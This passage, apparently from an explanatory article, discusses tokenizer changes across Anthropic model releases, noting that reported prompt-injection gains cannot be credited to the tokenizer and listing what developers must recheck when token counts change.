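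Neither announcement gives safety as a reason for the new tokenizer or compares the old and new tokenizers on an otherwise identical model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, but too much else changed between the two models to credit the tokenizer.

A new model can keep its predecessor's tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same tokenizer for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5. When the tokenizer changes, developers have to recheck anything that depends on token counts, including length limits, cost estimates and filters that flag text with too few characters per token.
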